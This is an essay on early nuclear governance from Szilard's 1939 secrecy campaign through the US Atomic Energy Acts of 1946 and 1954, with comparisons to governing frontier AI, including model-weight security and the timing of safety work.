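# Early nuclear governance, 1945 to 1957, and its lessons for governing advanced AI

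## What had to be decided in 1945, and why AI is compared with it

Early nuclear governance means the laws, proposals and institutions through which governments tried to control atomic energy from roughly 1944 to 1957. In that time a few governments decided who would own the technology, what they would keep secret, whether an international body would control it, and what such a body could inspect. The most ambitious proposals, known as "international control", called for binding international rules for atomic energy or an international owner for it. Negotiations on them failed in 1946 and an arms race followed. In 1957 governments founded a more modest body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which still exists. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have looked to this period for guidance on a technology that is also new, powerful and hard to confine to peaceful uses.

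### Fission and the two routes to a bomb

An atom's nucleus consists of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element, but the number of neutrons can vary, and physicists call the variants isotopes. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which has 146 neutrons. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which has 143.

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found that the nucleus broke into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that this splitting, which Frisch named fission, released a great deal of energy. Fission also released neutrons, which could split further nuclei and so release more neutrons. *The Manhattan Project* (Fehner and Gosling, 2012), a history for the US Department of Energy, explains that physicists quickly saw that such a chain reaction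 could produce heat and power if controlled, or a huge explosion if unchecked.

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, which in the 1940s meant uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-238 cannot sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Uranium-235 and plutonium were each produced by a different process.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. It is difficult because uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by their small difference in weight, which is only three neutrons per atom. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, did this at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In one method, gaseous diffusion, engineers pushed a gaseous uranium compound through a porous barrier that the lighter isotope crosses more readily. In another, they used a magnet to bend a stream of charged uranium particles, which deflects the lighter ones more.

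Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so it has to be made. In a reactor, uranium-238 captures a neutron and decays into neptunium, then plutonium. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, ordinary chemistry can separate them, which looked cheaper and simpler than separating uranium isotopes. Enrico Fermi's group ran the first self-sustaining reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and the project then built three large reactors at Hanford in Washington State.

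Making the nuclear material was the bottleneck in building the first bombs. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, the sites had enough enriched uranium and plutonium for them by mid-1945, after years of slow and difficult production. The project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war and employed 130,000 people at its peak. The uranium bomb was comparatively easy to assemble. A gun fired one piece of uranium-235 into another, and the designers were confident enough to use it on Hiroshima without a full test. Plutonium needed a harder design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of metal from all sides. The test of that design in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 used about 13½ pounds of plutonium. Almost every later control scheme dealt with ore, plants and material, and much less with finished bombs, because a bomb needed so little material.

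Power stations need the same things as bombs. Both start from the same ore. A plant that enriches uranium a little for reactor fuel can go on enriching it for weapons, and a uranium reactor makes plutonium as it runs. Technology that can serve both purposes is called dual-use. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the American study of international control published in March 1946, called peaceful and military development "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course (text reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*). It concluded that if a country promises not to build bombs but keeps a full atomic industry, its neighbours can rely only on its word, and their suspicion gives them a reason to start secret work of their own.

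### Who had what in late 1945

Only the United States had atomic bombs, or plants that could make more. Experts disagreed about how long that would last. Some argued that no other country could match America's accumulated knowledge and industry. The Acheson-Lilienthal report described these arguments and the "great and widespread skepticism" about them, since competent physicists everywhere knew the basic science and every country was already trying to build the kind of industry involved.

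The Soviet Union, which became the second nuclear power, was already working on a bomb before negotiations over nuclear weapons began. Its wartime programme started in February 1943 under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, with only about twenty physicists according to the Nuclear Museum. The bombing of Hiroshima prompted a much larger effort. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put all work on uranium under a Special Committee chaired by Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, calls what followed a crash programme.

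Britain started the first concerted bomb programme, but it ran short of resources and moved its experts into the American programme as a junior partner (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Canada also pooled its knowledge with Britain and the United States. After Hiroshima, Britain restarted its own programme.

The United Nations was the obvious home for any agreement, but it barely existed. Governments signed its Charter in San Francisco in June 1945, weeks before the first nuclear test, and its General Assembly did not meet until January 1946. The Charter gave responsibility for peace and security to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto a decision: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

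### From the Agreed Declaration to the UNAEC

On 15 November 1945 President Harry Truman read reporters the Agreed Declaration he had signed with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King (Truman Library, 1945). The three leaders accepted that there could be no adequate military defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly of them. They offered to exchange basic science with any nation that would do the same. But they would not share the "practical industrial application" of atomic energy until there were "effective, reciprocal, and enforceable safeguards", meaning inspections and other checks to keep its use peaceful. They withheld this information because military work depended largely on the same methods.

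The leaders said that no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee that "a nation bent on aggression" would not make bombs, but a few paragraphs later they made sharing industrial knowledge conditional on effective safeguards. The negotiators never really resolved this tension, so anyone who took the first statement seriously could put off sharing more or less forever.

They also asked for a United Nations commission to work out proposals in stages, each of which would build the confidence needed for the next. The commission might begin with exchanges of scientists and scientific information, then move to a full account of the world's raw materials.

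The Soviet government had not signed the declaration, so the next step was to involve it. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow from 16 to 26 December. Nobody there seriously opposed a commission, but the ministers argued about who would direct it.

Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, raised the matter first. On 17 December he told James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, that he thought the commission should report to the Security Council rather than the Assembly. Byrnes replied that this would let the Russians use the veto, according to the British note that the U.S. State Department published as *Record of Conversation, Prepared by the United Kingdom Delegation*. Five days later Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted the American plan with one change. He wanted the commission to be attached to the Security Council and "work under its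 direction", according to the U.S. State Department's minutes of the sixth formal session (1945).

Byrnes conceded that the commission should report to the Council but resisted letting the Council direct it. On 23 December he said that the two bodies would each have eleven members from the same states, and that someone might claim the commission could do nothing without positive orders. Molotov repeatedly argued that security was the main thing about atomic energy and that the Charter had made the Council responsible for security. According to the U.S. State Department's minutes of the informal meeting (1945), Bevin worried that the public would think the industrial side had been forgotten, and suggested that the Council might send special instructions "in appropriate cases" on matters affecting security. Molotov seems to have got most of what he wanted. Under the final wording, which was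 firmer than Bevin's, the Council "shall issue directions" on security matters, and the commission would be accountable to the Council on those matters.

Atomic energy came seventh and last in the conference communiqué, after the peace treaties, Japan, Korea, China, Romania and Bulgaria, in the copy cabled to General MacArthur that Japan's National Diet Library (1945) holds. On 24 January 1946 the Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) by its very first resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems …* (1946). The UN General Assembly's voting record shows 47 of the 51 members in favour, none against and four not voting. The commission consisted of every state on the Security Council, plus Canada. It was to make specific proposals on four things:

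- the exchange of basic scientific information for peaceful ends
- enough control over atomic energy to keep all its uses peaceful
- the elimination of atomic weapons, and other weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments
- safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", to protect states that complied against those that cheated.

These four tasks come almost word for word from the November declaration, which the Soviet Union had not helped to write. Agreeing to them committed states to little, because the commission could only make recommendations, and any permanent member of the Security Council could veto those on security. The American representative told the Assembly committee that examined the resolution that the new body could not compel any state to act, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's seventeenth plenary meeting (1946). Some delegations complained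 that the Council would decide which reports the Assembly saw, but none opposed the resolution on those grounds.

### What remained open

Nearly everything of substance was still undecided in January 1946:

- Who would own the ore, the plants and the fissile material? It could be private companies, national governments or an international body. Even within the United States, Congress had rival bills before it, one of them backed by the military.
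- What would stay secret? The three wartime partners had drawn a line between basic science and industrial practice, but scientists and officials could disagree about where a given fact fell.
- Who would inspect, and what could they see? "Inspection and other means" left room for anything from occasional visits to an international staff running the plants.
- Who could have weapons, and for how long? Everyone had endorsed their elimination. Nobody had agreed whether the United States would give up its bombs before, during or after the opening of Soviet territory to inspectors.

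The last of these was probably the hardest, because whichever side moved first would be at risk if the other then stopped. The table gives the main events before and after this point. Most of the dates come from Zaidi and Dafoe and from Fehner and Gosling. The date of the UNAEC vote comes from ICAAD's *Disarmament Negotiations*, a chronology that American officials prepared for the President.

| Date | Event |
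|---|---|
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb may be possible |
| 1942 | The United States commits itself to a full-scale bomb programme |
| February 1943 | The Soviet programme begins |
| May–August 1944 | The physicist Niels Bohr urges Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about international control |
| 16 July 1945 | First nuclear test, in New Mexico |
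| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 15 November 1945 | Agreed Declaration |
| 24 January 1946 | The General Assembly creates the UNAEC |
| March 1946 | Acheson-Lilienthal Report |
| June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents the American plan to the UNAEC; Andrei Gromyko presents the Soviet one |
| 1 August 1946 | Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, which creates the civilian US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) |
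| 30 December 1946 | The UNAEC backs the American plan by ten votes to none; the Soviet Union and Poland abstain |
| August 1949 | First Soviet nuclear test |
| October 1952 | First British nuclear test |
| November 1952 | The United States tests a hydrogen bomb |
| December 1953 | President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations |
| July 1957 | The IAEA's statute comes into force |

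### The Collingridge dilemma and the comparison with AI

The negotiators of 1945 faced a version of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what the controls should be. By the time the effects are plain, industries and armies depend on the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive.

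Atomic energy in 1945 fits the description only in part. There was no nuclear power industry to disrupt, and nobody knew what atomic electricity would be worth or how fast other countries would get the bomb. But the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown the technology's worst effect. Control was easy only in that Washington could do as it liked with its own plants, since it had no such power over the Soviet bomb project, which Beria's committee ran.

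AI is compared with nuclear technology because both came out of fast-moving science, have civil and military uses, and set powerful states competing at the risk of catastrophe. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found these likenesses cited repeatedly. Zaidi and Dafoe add a reason specific to the 1940s: influential people in the United States, which then had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, seriously considered giving it up, which is rare. They also warn that this is a single case in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, so how people reasoned and bargained is better evidence than the fact that they failed. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, warnings and a wider range of options. That seems right for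 concepts and warnings, but the wider range of options is less useful than it sounds, because the fact that statesmen once discussed a radical plan is no evidence that it would have worked.

As of December 2026, the strongest public frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading developers have stronger models that they have not released. Frontier models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and do a growing share of the research that goes into their successors. Methods for aligning them with human intentions and monitoring them remain imperfect. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind. More than a billion people already use AI, and private companies build most of it, whereas in 1945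 a government owned the nuclear plants and the public had no use for them. On Collingridge's account, then, AI is already well past the stage when it is easy to control, though its largest effects may still be unknown.

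## Scientists' warnings before the bomb was used, 1939 to 1945

Several physicists tried to influence how governments would handle atomic energy long before the Agreed Declaration. The first was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled Nazi Germany for London. In 1933 he realised that if one neutron could set off a nuclear reaction that released two more, the reaction would multiply and might power a bomb. He knew of no element that behaved this way, and nobody discovered fission until 1938. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace that Szilard mainly wanted the British authorities to fund the work. They declined, which was reasonable because nobody had observed the reaction he needed.

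In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected people to think the proposal premature until it was too late to act. This is close to the dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later.

### The attempt to withhold fission results

News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard, who had moved there, asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi believed a chain reaction was unlikely and thought the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume one would happen.

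On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris group was doing similar experiments, to say that he might later send a cable about secrecy. According to the historian Weart in *Scientists with a secret*, the letter made little impression because it looked like one man's private venture, and because Fermi wrote to Paris two days later about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

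The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, and that number determines whether a chain reaction is possible.

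On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals to establish who had discovered what and when, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

Many people supported the plan, including Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft in Britain. A rival group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed to cooperate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, then visiting the United States, doubted that fission could make a devastating bomb and that physicists could keep it secret from military experts. He still drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back its results.

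Joliot-Curie cabled in early April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and soon afterwards that he would publish. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. He and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away but nuclear power was much closer. They thought they might have trouble raising money for nuclear power if others published first. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made his group's discovery. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive.

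On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Within weeks scientists wrote to the British and German governments. Weart credits the paper with starting official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

It is less clear how much time the plan would have gained if Joliot-Curie had accepted it. Toby Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of a fission chain reaction within about a week of one another. German physicists could probably have measured the neutrons themselves before long.

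### What physicists withheld in 1940, and the German programme

Once war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while American scientists mostly continued. In April 1940, Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to act, but an admiral who was observing suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Szilard had already held back his own paper on how a reactor might work. He then helped to suppress two important results by other physicists. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split uranium-235 more readily. The moderator must absorb hardly any neutrons itself, and Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon met this requirement. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure for carbon's absorption, but he complied after George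 Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, made the same request. In May, Louis Turner at Princeton worked out that a reactor could make the element later named plutonium, and he agreed to delay his paper.

In June two Berkeley physicists published the discovery of neptunium, the step before plutonium, without seeing its connection to bombs. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a National Research Council committee, wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him fission papers before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no government involvement. Breit told the editors he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates, which partly met the objection that secrecy would deprive authors of credit. The war probably helped him more than this assurance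 did. France was falling, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier.

The carbon figure is the best evidence that secrecy hurt the German programme. Later in 1940 German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. Ord is more doubtful, because Soviet physicists published an accurate assessment of carbon in the *Physical Review* in 1940 and the Germans apparently did not notice. Withholding Turner's paper seems to have mattered less, since by Ord's account the Germans thought of the plutonium route on their own in July 1940.

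Secrecy also had unintended effects. Ord reports that the Soviets inferred an American bomb project when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals. Wellerstein describes how control of censorship passed from individual physicists to the journals, then to a civilian wartime agency and finally to the Army. The people who set up the system expected it to be temporary, but in 1946 Congress gave it a permanent basis in law.

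Grace drew lessons for AI from this history in a 2015 study of Szilard. *New report* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, gives her conclusions. She found that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", but that this may not have mattered much because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons. Hatz describes the success Grace found as limited or ambiguous at best. That seems fair, because Szilard got only part of what he wanted even though he foresaw the problem unusually early.

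His better-known warning, the letter that Einstein signed in August 1939, may have changed even less. Roosevelt responded by setting up the uranium committee, which spent little. Grace and Wellerstein both think the later American acceleration had other causes. In its 1941 MAUD report, a British committee concluded that a bomb was practical. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee, kept the report from his scientists until Mark Oliphant, a physicist on the British project, flew to the United States to find out what had happened to it.

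The letter was meant to keep Germany from getting the bomb first. A forum essay, *Are you really in a race?*, takes this as a warning for AI, since Germany had no comparable project. Ord thinks the race was reasonable given what scientists knew at the time, because Germany had started early and had the industrial capacity. These views are compatible, and together they suggest that a country that thinks it is in a race should keep checking whether its rival is competing. Ord is surprised by how little the Americans and British spied on the German programme before the Normandy landings.

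### Bohr's approach to Roosevelt and Churchill

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the Anglo-American project when he reached England. By then the question was what would happen after the bomb worked. In May 1944 he wrote to Churchill about the project and the competition between nations that it might cause (Bohr 1944, *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, Nuclear Museum copy). In August he had a long conversation with Roosevelt, based on a memorandum dated 3 July.

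*Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes long extracts from Bohr's first memorandum on the bomb. He argued that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage from the bomb. He thought countries could prevent a secret arms race only if they opened their industry and military preparations to one another, which they would do only in return for a guarantee of common security. He therefore wanted the United States and Britain to raise the matter with their wartime ally, the Soviet Union, before they had finished the bomb. In a second memorandum, written in March 1945, he warned that a later approach might look like "an attempt at coercion".

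As a small first step, he proposed that the governments ask each other what they would do if atomic energy turned out to work. They could do this without disclosing how to build anything. He also thought inspection was feasible, because making fissile material took large and distinctive plants, and he suggested a standing committee of experts to update the controls as the technology changed.

Churchill wanted an Anglo-American monopoly and rejected the idea outright. In September 1944 he and Roosevelt met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and agreed a short aide-memoire on the project, which the British code-named Tube Alloys. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944) states that the suggestion of telling the world, with a view to international control, "is not accepted". The two leaders agreed to keep collaborating after the war, and called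 for enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought there was little danger of a leak by Bohr, according to Bush's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* of 23 September 1944.

Ord argues that, in hindsight, Bohr's plan had little downside because Soviet spies were already reporting on the project. Gosling (1999), in *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb*, writes that Bohr knew the Soviets had been aware of it since 1942. But it is hard to say whether talks would have achieved much. Bohr's first step would have required almost nothing of the Soviet Union, but the later ones would have required Stalin to open factories and military sites to foreigners. The best argument for the approach is that it would have tested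 his willingness to do so with little downside, before the Americans had a weapon to bargain with.

### The Bush-Conant memorandum

Roosevelt did not show the aide-memoire to his advisers. On 22 September he called Bush to the White House, and Bush left suspecting that Roosevelt wanted to keep world peace through an Anglo-American monopoly. Three days later, Bush wrote in another *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that Roosevelt had thought the matter "only part way through". After Roosevelt's death, American officials could not find an authenticated copy of Roosevelt and Churchill's agreement, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask London for one.

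Stimson urged Bush and James Conant, a chemist who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, to write down their own views, which they did on 30 September. According to the US Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, they argued that a monopoly would not last because the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years. They therefore recommended that an international organisation oversee the free exchange of all scientific information, with unimpeded access to laboratories, factories and military facilities throughout the world. According to the National Security Archive (2005), which published the memorandum, they also raised the possibility of enormously powerful hydrogen bombs.

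Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt, so it changed nothing while he was alive. Bush kept making the argument, and in a September 1945 letter that Wellerstein quotes to Grace, he told Truman that sharing science would not give away the bomb, because its secrets lay mainly in construction details and manufacturing processes. Critics said that sharing would mean giving up "the gun on our hip" during difficult negotiations. Bush replied that the gun had no powder in it, since the United States could not draw it. Two months later, the Agreed Declaration made much the same distinction between basic science and industrial practice.

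The estimate of three or four years was also much more accurate than the main competing estimate, from Groves, who told officials in 1945 that the Soviets would need twenty years. The Soviets tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima and nearly five years after the memorandum.

### The Interim Committee and the Franck Report

In May 1945 Stimson formed the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials, to advise on using the bomb and on atomic policy after the war. Bush and Conant argued for exchanging information within an international organisation. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, wanted to push ahead with production and use the American monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. The committee mostly followed Byrnes. It tentatively decided that the United States should stay ahead while seeking political agreements with Moscow. On 1 June it concluded that the United States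 should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, as the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts.

Stimson briefed Truman on 6 June. He proposed an international committee with complete power to inspect, and said that the United States should disclose no secrets until such control existed. According to the National Security Archive, he and Truman also agreed that any atomic partnership would depend on Soviet concessions over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. They were now treating the bomb as something to trade, whereas Bohr had wanted to use talks about it to build trust.

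Arthur Compton, who headed the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, reported the committee's findings to his staff in early June. Seven of them, including Szilard and chaired by the physicist James Franck, completed a written reply on 11 June. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) opposed dropping the bomb on a city without warning and proposed demonstrating it first (Wellerstein, 2012, *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*). The scientists expected other countries to have bombs within ten years. They asked the government to treat the bomb as a question of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency", with international control as the main aim (quoted in Vaynman, 2005). They thought a surprise attack would start an arms race and make an agreement to stop it harder to reach.

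The Interim Committee had a panel of four scientists, Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer. Ord writes that they considered many ideas for a demonstration and reluctantly concluded that none would make Japan surrender. Oppenheimer and others did persuade the committee to recommend that Truman tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, and perhaps suggest later talks on making it "an aid to peace".

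By the time Truman met Stalin at Potsdam in July, Stimson had begun to doubt that any control body could work with a state that relied on secret police. After a session on 24 July, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not say it was atomic or propose talks. Stalin already knew about the weapon from his spies.

The scientists had little access to the people who made the decisions. In 1941, following Roosevelt's wishes, Bush had told them to leave policy alone and only help make the bomb. Ord calls this a large mistake and suggests that the government could have commissioned written advice from them with no obligation to follow it. That might have improved the analysis, but it would not have guaranteed that decision-makers considered it. Bush and Conant held high office, and the secretary of war was sympathetic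 to them, but their memorandum still never reached the President.

### Soviet espionage and the timing of AI safety work

The secrecy that blocked these proposals did not keep the Soviet Union from learning about the bomb. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, about two months after the British completed it. In 1943 spies revealed that a reactor could run on natural uranium and make plutonium for a bomb. In 1945 the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs and the machinist David Greenglass supplied details of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos, the project's bomb-design laboratory. Ord cites estimates that this espionage saved the Soviets one or two years.

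The Americans revealed some information themselves. On 12 August 1945 they published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, partly to define what scientists could discuss. The first version included a sentence about reactor poisoning, a problem they had meant to keep secret. They cut the sentence from the second version, but the Soviets compared the two line by line and noticed the deletion.

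Ord applies this history to a plan in which an AI developer builds very capable systems first and works on safety and control just before they reach general intelligence. He argues that even with security as good as that of Los Alamos, key ideas would leak in roughly two months to two years. Rivals would be close behind, leaving almost no time for safety work, so developers have to do it alongside the rest of development. He accepts that the Soviets had unusual advantages, including well-placed communist sympathisers, but thinks a belief in open technology could motivate leakers in a similar way. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe worry that secrecy itself damages deliberation inside governments and the trust that cooperation needs.

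Ord's conclusion is more convincing than his argument for it. Spying shortened the American lead but did not come close to removing it. The Soviets had very detailed information on the plutonium bomb by October 1945, but still needed almost four more years to test one because they had to find uranium and build reactors and plants. Some ideas also leaked more slowly than Ord allows. The Americans worked out the plutonium route in May 1940, and the Soviets learned of it nearly three years later.

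A thief could steal a finished AI model, not only its design. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they determine what it can do. Someone who copied them could run the model on suitable chips without repeating the training. A report commissioned by the US government warned that poor security at leading AI companies made such theft more likely, according to Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024). The warning does not establish how often theft succeeds, but a single theft could reduce a developer's lead far more than Fuchs's spying reduced that of the United States.

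Rivals may not need to steal anything, though, because the best downloadable models trail the best public ones by only some months. A developer that put off safety work and planned to catch up during its lead might therefore have only months to do it, even with perfect security. Unreleased models could make the true lead longer, but a company cannot safely rely on its lead when it cannot see what its rivals are holding back. Ord's advice to do the safety work early therefore holds even if his estimate of the leaks is wrong.

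## The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946

While diplomats set up the UNAEC, Congress was deciding what to do with the existing US atomic plants. The Army had built and run them under wartime powers that would soon lapse. Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, had drafted a bill for the Interim Committee in the summer of 1945. Congress fought over that bill and its replacement for ten months.

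### The May-Johnson bill and the scientists' lobby

Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the War Department's bill on 3 October 1945. It proposed nine part-time commissioners and a full-time administrator to run the programme. Serving military officers could have held these posts, and the President would have had little power to remove the commissioners. The commission could have controlled almost any research on atomic energy, and anyone who broke its security rules would have risked a long prison term.

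May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, wanted the bill passed quickly. He held one day of hearings and called four witnesses, all supporters: Groves, Bush, Conant and Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor as secretary of war. When scientists protested, he allowed a second day, at which Szilard and Herbert Anderson spoke against the bill. But Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, who were among the most senior physicists, urged Congress to pass it promptly because they feared that delay would leave the laboratories without direction.

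Younger scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed local associations, which merged as the Federation of Atomic Scientists (soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists) and opened an office in Washington. They thought that military control and strict secrecy would stifle ordinary research and ruin the chances of an international agreement. The Senate also helped their cause by setting up a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, after Senator Arthur Vandenberg objected to sending the bill to the military committee. Truman supported the War Department at first but changed his mind.

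McMahon introduced his own bill on 20 December. It provided for five full-time civilian commissioners whom the President could dismiss, made the government the only owner of fissile material, and left scientists free to publish basic research. James Newman, who helped draft it, later described the result as "an island of socialism in the midst of a free enterprise economy".

### The spy ring and the rewriting of the bill

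Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with documents about a spy ring. The public learned of the ring in February 1946, when an American broadcaster reported the story and the Canadian police detained suspects. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had given the Soviets samples of uranium.

McMahon's committee, which was then revising his bill, replaced the section on "Dissemination of Information" with one on "Control of Information" and dropped the presumption that scientists could publish. Vandenberg also proposed a military board that could review everything the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did. After another round of protests, he accepted a weaker body, the Military Liaison Committee, which could object to decisions affecting defence and appeal to the President through the service secretaries. Truman signed the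 Act on 1 August 1946, and the AEC took over from the Army at the end of the year.

The scientists won civilian control but got little of what they wanted on secrecy. The final Act allowed the death penalty for people who passed on secrets with intent to injure the United States.

### Ownership, secrecy and oversight under the Act

The Act gave the AEC title to all fissile material in the country, including any produced later. Only the AEC could own plants that produced it in quantity. Private firms still ran the plants as contractors, with General Electric operating Hanford and Union Carbide operating Oak Ridge. Companies could mine uranium, but they needed a licence to transfer the mined ore. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for weapons.

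Ordinarily, a fact becomes secret when an official classifies it, but the Act made all "restricted data" secret unless the AEC released it. It defined restricted data as all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using that material for power. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". Read literally, the rule covers a calculation that a private citizen does at home with no access to government files.

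The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. Other publications then printed similar material, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled.

The Act also cut off Britain. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Quebec in 1943 to work together on the bomb, and at Hyde Park in 1944 to continue after the war, but hardly anyone in Congress knew this. The Act banned exchanges with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, and the rules on restricted data blocked most of the rest. Congress had taken the condition in the Agreed Declaration and applied it to the two allies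 who had signed that declaration with Truman. (It also narrowed what American negotiators at the United Nations could offer.)

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build an atomic bomb. The Act was meant to keep the bomb in American hands, but it gave a close ally one more reason to make its own. Bevin also wanted a British bomb for the sake of Britain's standing in Washington. Congress loosened the Act's ban in 1954 and again in 1958, when the two countries resumed full cooperation on weapons.

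Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the AEC, which worked largely in secret. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and unlike most joint committees, it could send bills to both chambers. The committee became very powerful because few other members of Congress could see the information they would have needed to disagree with it. It also became a keen advocate of nuclear power, so the AEC's main outside overseer had much the same goals as the AEC. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

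### The 1954 Act and the Price-Anderson cap

Full government ownership lasted eight years, until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under AEC licences. Britain and the Soviet Union were building power reactors by the early 1950s, and RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), a commentary from a Singapore research school, attributes the change to American fear of falling behind. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it, and had to show that the plant would give "adequate protection" to public health and safety. The restricted data rules stayed in place, and the government owned the fuel and leased it to companies until 1964.

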